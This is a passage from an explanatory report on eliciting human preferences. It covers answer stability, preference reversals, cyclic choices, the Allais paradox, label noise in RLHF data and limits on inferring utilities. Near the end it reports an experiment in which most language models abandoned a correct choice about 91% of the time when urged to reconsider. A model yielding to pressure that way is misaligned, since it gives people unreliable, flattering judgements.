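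For a long list, the program could start with an even simpler question, asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each option. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) suggests using these ratings to find the promising options and comparisons to separate the best of them. The method is for several evaluators, but a single engineer could also quickly reject most of 75 signal settings and then rank the rest.

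## How often do people change their answers, and what does that do to the estimate?

In simulations, the researcher sets the error rate, and the simulations described so far used rates from almost zero to 30%. The rate in real people is harder to measure because nobody knows their true utilities, so researchers can't tell which answers are wrong. But they can ask the same question again later and measure *response stability*, the share of repeats on which a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%.

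### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the second and larger of their two studies, each patient's profile gave the years of life the transplant would add, number of elderly dependants, years spent waiting, expected working hours after the transplant, and obesity level. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

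The same six questions appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers designed three to be easy and three to be hard. They shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise.

| | Participants analysed | Stability on easy cases | Stability on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 19 | about 99% | 89.7% to 95.3% |
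| Second study | 52 | 99.0% to 99.6% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

In two of the first study's "hard" cases, participants chose the same patient 92% of the time, so those cases were not very hard. In the four cases that did divide people, the tables show that 10% to 14% of answers changed. The paper's abstract gives 10–18%, but no figure in the tables reaches 18%.

In the second study, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six cases. On the hard cases, individuals gave their usual answer between 50% and 100% of the time. In one hard case the choices split 53 to 47, but the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the disagreement in the group came from people with fairly steady but different views.

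Stability slightly overstates how consistent people are. Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten answers would score 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Stability is also higher than the chance that two answers agree. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers by the same person to a hard kidney case agreed about 80% of the time. This 80% is the figure to compare with studies that ask each question only twice.

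Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with far more people and eight features per patient. Participants completed up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. They changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

### Who dropped out

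Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, which 30 and 82 people signed up for. They analysed those who answered at least half of the questions, and only 17 and 29 people answered all of them. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of these, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Their main results therefore describe the 404, about a third of those who passed the checks.

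People who return for a fifth session of kidney questions are probably more careful than those who leave after the first, so the rate of changed answers among everyone who started may well be higher than the measured rate. Both teams also discarded unusually slow answers, which could raise measured stability a little, because people in the first project took longer when they went against their usual choice. The longest intervals have data from the fewest people, which weakens any conclusion about gradual change.

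All the participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices. Transplant doctors might change their answers less often, because they have thought about such cases before, or more often, because they see more considerations in each one.

### Models fitted to different sessions

Six repeated questions say little about a person's preferences as a whole. Boerstler and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients, which in the second study meant 5.76 million pairs. As a baseline, they did the same for an artificial chooser that always applied one fixed list of priorities. These are the average agreement rates for random forests, a standard type of nonlinear model:

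| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Artificial chooser, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even for a perfectly consistent chooser, models fitted to different sessions disagreed on more than 11% of pairs, because one session has too few answers to determine a model. More than half of the disagreement between models of a real person's sessions would therefore have occurred even if the person had answered with perfect consistency.

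The researchers attribute the remaining seven to nine percentage points to people changing how they decide. But random errors would also lower agreement, even if a person's priorities stayed the same, because each session's model would fit different errors. A simulated chooser with fixed priorities and a realistic error rate would have been a more informative baseline.

People agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers, but the gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data. The comparison between strangers used models based on up to ten sessions of each person's answers, while the comparison of people with themselves used models based on one session, which are more erratic.

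### Which answers people change

The best-supported explanation for why people change their answers is that the two options are close in value to them. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a linear utility to each participant's answers, then calculated the gap in utility between the two patients. They scaled everyone's weights to the same length so that a person who was erratic throughout would not automatically seem to face closer choices. On the hard cases, people's answers were more stable when the gap was larger (rank correlation 0.54). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern after estimating the weights only from questions they had not repeated.

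Haste explains much less. Average stability was about the same with or without the quick answers. Within the hard cases, people spent longer on the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one case). Accidental clicks can't explain much either. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, though some may have clicked through without reading.

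Stability may depend on how many features a person tries to weigh. In the larger study, people whose choices depended on many features changed their answers more often than people who relied on one or two. The number of features on which the patients differed did not matter much by itself. In one easy case they differed on all five, as in the hard cases, and stability was still 99%.

These findings are all correlational, since nobody varied how close the options were while holding everything else fixed. But they fit the random utility models from earlier in this report, in which errors are most common when the options have nearly equal utility. Keswani and colleagues present the link between instability and difficulty as evidence that instability is more than random noise. The link is evidence against noise that affects every question equally, but random errors added to fixed utilities would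 also produce it.

Even committed annotators change their answers quite often on close calls, which complicates quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes asking annotators the same question twice and paying them based on how often their answers match, on the assumption that a committed annotator's answers rarely differ. Such a scheme would need easy questions or an allowance for hard ones.

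### Gambles and AI answers

Economists have repeated questions about gambles for more than seventy years. *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) put 100 pairwise choices to people on two occasions and used the answers to compare theories of choice under risk. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) had 155 people make the same 47 choices four times in one sitting. Two answers by the same person to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people made 72 choices twelve times over three days, and agreement was 76.0%.

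Both numbers are close to the 80% for hard kidney cases, although here one randomly selected choice determined a real payment. Paying people does not seem to stop them from changing their answers. A 2001 experiment by Hey found 89.8% agreement, but it compared only consecutive rounds, and Spicer and colleagues found that agreement falls as the time between repeats grows. Repeating the gambles in the same order made no difference.

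People also became more consistent with practice, but in the first experiment they chose the gamble with the higher expected value, the usual standard for a better choice, slightly less often as they went on. They increasingly picked whichever gamble was less likely to pay the worst amount. A person can become more predictable by adopting a shortcut, so high stability alone does not show that a program has found what the person values.

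Judgements of AI answers may be less stable still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to one of their own past queries, where one answer drew on remembered details about them and the other did not. Ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later:

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
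| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Participants could also say "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. With so few comparisons, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but it points in the same direction as the kidney and gambling results. The researchers decided to test their models only on the "much better" judgements.

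Some evidence comes from scores instead of choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined data of the kind developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward function fitted to human judgements. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers looked closely at 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

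The researchers selected these 44 cases for their large differences, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such changes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They reasoned that a routine greeting gives nobody grounds for a firm opinion.

Some judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again. They repeated 16 to 19 of 24 ratings exactly, depending on the type of similarity, and never changed a rating by more than one point. But they were judging similarity, which an annotator can check against the text, rather than stating a preference.

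### What asking again achieves

Suppose the traffic engineer gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, independently on each occasion. If the program asks three times and takes the majority, the result is wrong when two or three of the answers are wrong:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 15% to 6%. The program can get the same result with an average of 2.26 questions instead of three by asking a third time only when the first two answers differ.

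| Each answer wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% |

Repeating a question works best when the engineer's answers are already reliable. At an error rate of 45%, asking five times achieves almost nothing. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition will help. If the engineer is always right on half of the questions and wrong 30% of the time on the other half, the average is still 15%, but the majority of three answers is wrong in 11% of cases, compared with 6% if every question had a 15% error rate.

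A program can also ask about different pairs and combine the answers in a model, which uses the extra questions better than repeating the same pair. By information theory, an error-free answer to a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit, and an answer with a 15% chance of error carries at most 0.39 bits. At that error rate, locating one weight to within 1/32, which took five error-free answers in the earlier example, would take at least about 13 answers on average. The real number would be higher, because questions that halve the range get harder for the person as the estimate improves.

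All these calculations assume independent errors. If the engineer spent the morning reading complaints from tram passengers and puts too much weight on trams all afternoon, every repeat that afternoon contains the same error. Suppose the error has two normally distributed parts of equal size, one that stays the same for the whole session and one that is new for each answer. If a single answer is still wrong 15% of the time, the majority of three is now wrong 11% of the time. Even with unlimited repeats in that session, the majority would be wrong 7% of the time.

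Spreading the repeats over several days helps because a person's mood varies from day to day. It does not help with errors that are present every day, such as those caused by the wording of the question, which the next section covers. Someone who recognises a question and repeats the earlier answer from memory looks very stable but provides no new information.

A group's errors can also lean in one direction. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link between consistency and ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the link is real, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would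 not remove the bias.

### Why mistakes about close calls cost little

If errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the likeliest mistakes are also the cheapest. When two options differ in utility by d, a person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)) and loses d by doing so. The average loss from one choice is therefore

d/(1 + exp(d)).

With the traffic engineer's utilities, which are measured in weighted seconds of delay, this gives:

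| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 1.2 (A and C) | 23% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 5 (A and B) | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The average loss never exceeds 0.28, however far apart the options are. This limit no longer holds if some errors have nothing to do with how close the options are. For example, an engineer who presses the wrong button one time in ten loses 0.5 on average when choosing between A and B, and more when the options are further apart.

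The formula also covers only a direct choice between the two options. When a program estimates weights from the answer, a mistake about one close pair can affect its recommendation about a very different pair, as the example of a wrong first answer showed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a program cannot simply avoid hard questions, because they are the most informative about where a person's preference switches.

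The utility at stake is small only for the person who answers. Someone who finds two kidney patients almost equally deserving loses almost nothing by choosing either, but the choice matters a great deal to the patients. A policy that settles such cases by how one person happened to answer one day is hard to defend to the patient who isn't chosen, even if its regret is close to zero.

### Noise or a change of mind

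So far, a changed answer has counted as an error. But the person may have changed their mind, in which case the later answer is the right one. Two answers aren't enough to tell which happened, but a longer series sometimes is. Suppose the engineer chooses A over C six times out of ten. If the four exceptions are scattered, noise is a natural explanation. If they are the last four answers, a change of mind is more likely, since a random order would put all four at the beginning or all four at the end only about one time in a hundred.

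Gradual change also makes sessions that are further apart agree less. Keswani and colleagues found this when they compared models fitted to different sessions, but the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −0.12. Over two weeks, most of the instability seems to be noise or short-lived moods, with some drift. They did not measure changes over years.

The drift varied between participants. The 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both more stable than the median relied more and more on their single most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

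The 153 people who were below the median on both measures were much harder to predict. Networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in this group than in the most stable one. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in the unstable group rose significantly over time in three of four tests.

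Some of this extra error is unavoidable and does no harm. If a person departs from their usual answer 15% of the time at random, even a perfect model of their utility function will mispredict 15% of their answers. A model can, however, predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, close to the 74% rate at which people repeated them. But if each answer matches the person's usual view 85% of the time, two answers will agree 74% of the time, and a model that always predicted the usual view could be right in about 85% of cases.

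Some reversals happen because the person is indifferent between the options, not because they made an error or changed their mind. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times and let them postpone a decision for a small fee. If someone chose different lotteries from the same set at different times, the researchers treated those lotteries as tied. On this reading, about a quarter of the participants followed a single ranking throughout all 75 decisions. The method has to be used with restraint, because treating every reversal as a tie would also count errors and changes of mind as indifference.

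The same experiment found signs of learning. In the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first, although they received no feedback. The increase is a reason to begin with a few practice questions and exclude them from the estimate. It is weaker evidence that later answers are closer to the truth, given the shortcuts that Spicer and colleagues observed.

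A program that treats a real change in preferences as noise can choose a policy the person never liked best. Suppose the engineer's weight on car delay is 0.4 in the first week, which makes A the best setting, and 0.7 in the second, which makes B the best. A program that pools the answers might estimate a weight near 0.55 and recommend C. The loss is small here, at 1.2 weighted seconds by the first week's preferences and 0.1 by the second's, because C is a compromise between A and B. If the list had no good compromise, the loss could be much larger. Giving recent answers more weight would move the estimate towards B, but if the second week was only a passing mood, the program would be following the wrong preference.

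## Do answers depend on how the question is put, and can a model correct for it?

Chance errors go in both directions, so they gradually cancel out as the person answers more questions. But if the format of the questions pushes every answer the same way, asking more of them only raises the program's confidence in a wrong estimate. Psychologists have studied these systematic errors since the 1960s, mostly with small gambles, because the experimenter knows exactly what each option offers.

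### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between paired bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

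Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Two further experiments used buying prices and real play. The percentages below are shares of the cases in which people had chosen the bet in question:

| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
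|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real play | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether chance errors alone could explain the mismatch between choices and prices. Even when they allowed different error rates for choosing and pricing, no pair of rates reproduced the results of any of the three experiments. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale, they rated their preference for the safe bet about as strong when their prices later contradicted it (3.10) as when they did not (3.06).

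Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. In the experiment with buying prices, people offered more for the long shot when its prize was larger (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had no relation to their choices (−0.03). The size of the possible losses was related to choices but not to prices.

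In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas reversed their preferences too, so the effect is not limited to students.

### One person, two utility functions

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published the answers of one student who considered these two bets:

- Long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, otherwise a loss of 150.
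- Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, otherwise a loss of 100.

The student chose the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

A program could use either kind of answer to estimate his utility function for points. If losing 150 points has utility 0 and winning 1,600 has utility 1, the long shot's expected utility is 11/36, or about 0.31. The two methods then give:

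| Method | Answer | Utility of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price | 550 points are as good as the long shot | Below 0.31, since 550 points have a utility of 0.31 |
| Choice | The safe bet is better than the long shot | Above 0.31, since the safe bet never pays more than 400 |

No utility function that rises with the number of points fits both answers. Repeating the questions wouldn't expose the problem, because each method put the bets in the same order all three times.

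A program that collects only ordered answers avoids this conflict because it never requires a price. But people's choices alone can also violate expected utility, or even be inconsistent with any utility function.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose the engineer cares most about trams but doesn't trust the simulator to be accurate to within 10 seconds. If two settings differ by more than 10 seconds of tram delay, the engineer picks the one that is better for trams, and otherwise the one that is better for cars. Under this rule, C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. No utility function can represent these answers, even though the engineer tried to follow a sensible rule and did so without error.

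In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to detect people using such a rule. From the first gamble to the fifth, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 and the prize fell from $5 to $4. A black sector on a disc showed the chance of winning, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and the last.

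These eight then compared each of the ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose each gamble over the next in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the fifth over the first in 85%. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and five of these cases were statistically significant by Tversky's test.

Researchers have argued about these results since. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in the test and found only one significant case. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that a cycle in majority choices doesn't prove the person ever had cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in three buildings during the week. Two times out of three, she prefers the alumni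 centre to the library. She prefers the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, just as often, although her ranking on any given day contains no cycle.

If a person always has some ranking but the ranking varies, then for any three options

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices reach this limit exactly (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1). The student described above exceeds it for the first, third and fifth gambles (0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15). With only 20 answers per pair, an excess can also arise by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed many datasets and concluded that significant violations were no more common than chance would produce.

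Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Violations of transitive preference*, reporting that Bayesian analyses of several replications found strong evidence against the varying-ranking explanation for about a quarter of participants. They also suggest that many people weigh differences in chance and prize against each other rather than ignoring small differences. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices fit a threshold rule.

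Some people therefore seem to have cyclic preferences, at least about options designed to produce them. The design matters a lot. When Tversky tried three sets of gambles on 36 new students, 13 passed the screening test with the original set, but only six and eight passed with the other two. A traffic engineer's list of settings is not designed to produce cycles, so rankings that vary from day to day, which the previous section discussed, may be the more common problem.

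### The pull of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to expected utility in 1953. It consists of two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 100 million francs for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second question | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

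Many people take the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first answer means that

u(100) > 0.1 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(100) > 0.1 × u(500). The second answer means exactly the opposite. The questions differ only in what happens in the remaining 89% of cases, where both options pay 100 million in the first question and nothing in the second. By the independence condition, this shared part should make no difference.

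*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) attributes such choices to a *certainty effect*, in which people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable compared with outcomes that are certain. In the paper's version of the problem, 59% of 75 people showed Allais's pattern of choices and nobody showed the reverse.

But the Allais paradox depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox fragile. They found that it tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical, or when the middle prize is close to the top one, and tends to reverse when the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with small sums, only 5% to 8% of people violated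 expected utility in either direction.

The certainty effect could distort the standard gamble, which always compares a certain outcome with a risky one. Suppose the engineer is indifferent between C for certain and an 80% chance of A, with B otherwise, so the utility of C is 0.80. The engineer then compares a 25% chance of C with a smaller chance of A, again with B otherwise. By independence, the engineer should be indifferent when the chance of A is 20%. An engineer who is drawn to certainty may be indifferent at 15%, which makes the utility of C only 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. A controller with a 70% chance of performing like A, and otherwise like B, would therefore rank below C on the first estimate and above it on the second.

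This kind of discrepancy is called the common-ratio effect. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) analyzed 14,909 observations and found that this effect, too, varies with the design. A program can reduce the risk by leaving guaranteed outcomes out of its questions, but this makes the questions harder to understand.

### Does the preference exist before the question?

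According to the *constructed-preference* view, which the psychologist Paul Slovic helped to develop, people often form a preference while answering. They use whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference. The student with the two bets may have had no preference between them before being asked.

The rival view is that people have stable preferences but report them with error, which may be systematic. For example, a person who starts from the prize when naming a price may consistently name one that is too high. Someone who understands this bias can correct for it.

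Reversals that mostly go one way rule out purely random error, but they could reflect either a constructed preference or a biased report of a stable one. Ghafouri and colleagues list some signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. Stability over time alone is not enough, as the student's answers show. Agreement between different question formats is better evidence, provided the formats do not share a bias.

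Another test is to show people the contradiction. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people in the experiment with real play. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after seeing how their answers would let someone take points from them again and again. Two refused to change. Most people changed an answer, which suggests they saw it as a mistake, but the interviewer also pressed them harder the longer they resisted.

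Experiments on *choice blindness* provide evidence that people construct their preferences. In the original study, researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Later work found that the swaps also affected people's subsequent choices between the same faces. This is hard to reconcile with a preference that existed beforehand and stayed fixed.

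Which view fits better probably depends on the question. A traffic engineer may have a settled opinion about cars and trams but may never have considered how much the queue on a particular side road matters.

### Feedback used to train AI

The same issues arise when developers train AI systems on human judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that people scored identical content differently (see the previous section), also looked for inconsistent scores on similar content in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

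By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. These rates alone are not evidence that people lack preferences, because 15 points is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If the changes were random and followed a bell curve, about 32% would be larger than 15 points.

Three pairs of requests in the PluriHarms data had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of 281 cases, a person's two harm scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful, but people scored the less harmful one at least 15 points higher in 8% of 392 cases.

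Wording may explain many of these differences, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the data can't show how much people's scores would have varied with identical wording. With only seven pairs of requests, one or two unusual pairs could also have had a large influence.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested choice blindness in the kind of task used for RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response the participant had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

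One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response instead, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But some participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked, so they seemed to remember their choice even though they didn't mention a swap.

The 91% of missed swaps does not measure errors in training data, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses and the program records the original click. Participants also saw only one response on the justification page, without a label, so they had to recognise a text they had read once. The experiment does show that people's explanations are weak evidence for the preferences behind their choices. This matters for the previous section's suggestion that researchers ask people for their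 reasons when their answers drift.

Wu separately tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. He randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels and trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the smaller model's average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

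The Bradley–Terry formula explains why accuracy can hold up while the gap shrinks. Suppose people prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 2.2. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, people appear to prefer it 74% of the time, and the estimated difference falls to 1.0. Random errors like these leave the order of the responses intact, so accuracy stays steady, but a developer who needs the distances will underestimate them.

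Errors that lean one way can do much more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, both models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did far less damage. The earlier point that mistakes about close calls do little harm applies to a person who is merely unsure, who gets about half of the close calls wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

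Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. As the share of wrong labels rose, a model trained on the original labels scored the chosen responses lower. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random picks, although the faulty model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer would notice this extreme case, since accuracy also falls to chance, but could miss a milder one.

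Replacing the human judges with language models doesn't clearly help. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, and nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when the prompt correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model abandoned that choice about 91% of the time. Many of these models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are much less capable than the best current ones.

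### Can a model of human error undo the bias?

If researchers knew exactly how people turn preferences into answers, a program could work backwards from the answers. The difficulty is that it would have to learn both the preferences and the errors from the same data. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Suppose the engineer always chooses A over C. There are at least two explanations:

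- The engineer prefers A and always chooses the better option.
- The engineer prefers C and always chooses the worse option.

Both explanations predict every answer perfectly, so observing more choices cannot show which is right. The second is also about as simple as the first, because a computer program that minimises a score is about as short as one that maximises it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem in general. It may even favour the theory that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, because a realistic account of human biases takes much longer to write down.

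A program therefore needs assumptions about people that don't come from their behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a very small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred utilities.

Suppose an engineer follows the Bradley–Terry formula but presses a button at random in 1% of trials, and the program doesn't account for this. If two options differ in utility by 10 units, the engineer picks the worse one about once in 200 trials, and the program infers a difference of only 5.3, the same as it would infer if the options differed by 100 units.

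For closer options, the same mistake has little effect. The program would estimate the difference of 1.2 between A and C as 1.18. This fits Hong and colleagues' more encouraging result that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred utilities is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people then lead to better estimates. Their experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human data, supported the theory.

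People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that observes the repeated choices a person makes while learning from experience, but not how much the person enjoyed the results.

The first assumption is only that the person improves, so that the average loss from choosing something other than the best option shrinks towards zero. The program can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person's last choice is the favourite. But it cannot learn the utilities of the other options. If someone chooses the same option every time, that option may be far better than the rest, or all the options may be equally good. The program's total error in estimating utilities can therefore keep growing in proportion to the number of observations.

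The program can learn more if the person's mistakes are informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with the person's estimate of its utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that these estimates approach the true utilities. The program can then recover the whole utility function from how often the person chooses each option. If the person learns at a typical rate, the program's average error falls roughly with the inverse square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

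This guarantee depends on the person's mistakes taking exactly the form assumed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for people with limited mental abilities, since it requires them to end up with perfect estimates of the utilities.

### How much modest assumptions can achieve

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that preferences cannot be learned from behaviour without any assumptions. Few people would object to assuming that the engineer is trying to answer truthfully and usually picks the better option when the difference is large. This assumption excludes an engineer who always chooses the worse option, but not one with subtler biases. A program can detect some of these biases by varying the questions.

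Suppose the engineer tends to favour the setting on the left of the screen. The program shows A and C many times in both positions, and the engineer chooses A 85% of the time when it is on the left and 67% when it is on the right. The log odds of choosing A are about 1.7 and 0.7. Their average, 1.2, is the difference in utility between A and C, and half the gap between them, 0.5, is the effect of being on the left. A program that always showed A on the left would have estimated the difference in utility as 1.7.

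This correction works because swapping the sides doesn't change the options, so any effect of position must be a bias. Prices and choices are harder to reconcile. If they imply different utilities, at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Favoring one format requires other grounds, such as Lichtenstein and Slovic's evidence that people rely too much on the prize when they name prices. The program could also show the person the conflict and ask for a considered answer, without pressing them as Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer did.

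Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking a small share of the questions for consistency over time, between wordings, between orders of presentation and between related items, which takes much less work than repeating every question. They object to treating all inconsistency as noise, even in a flexible model, because an answer with no preference behind it should be treated differently from one that depends on the wording. A program might discard the first kind of answer and, for the second, ask the question in several ways. No one yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

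Consistency checks also miss any misunderstanding that a person applies every time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently without answering the question the researchers intended. Interviewing people about how they understand the question is a better way to find such misunderstandings.

The program can leave the disagreement unresolved when both formats lead to the same policy or to policies of nearly equal value. If it keeps both estimates, it can calculate the possible loss and ask the engineer to reconsider only when that loss is large.

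## How is a policy trained on an elicited utility function?

Once a program has estimated the engineer's utility function, it can choose from a list of finished signal settings with a little arithmetic. Training a policy that reacts to waiting cars and trams takes more work, because a program usually has to try out signal changes in a simulator many times and keep those that lead to higher utility. The engineer can answer the questions before, during or after this training.

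### Before, after or during training

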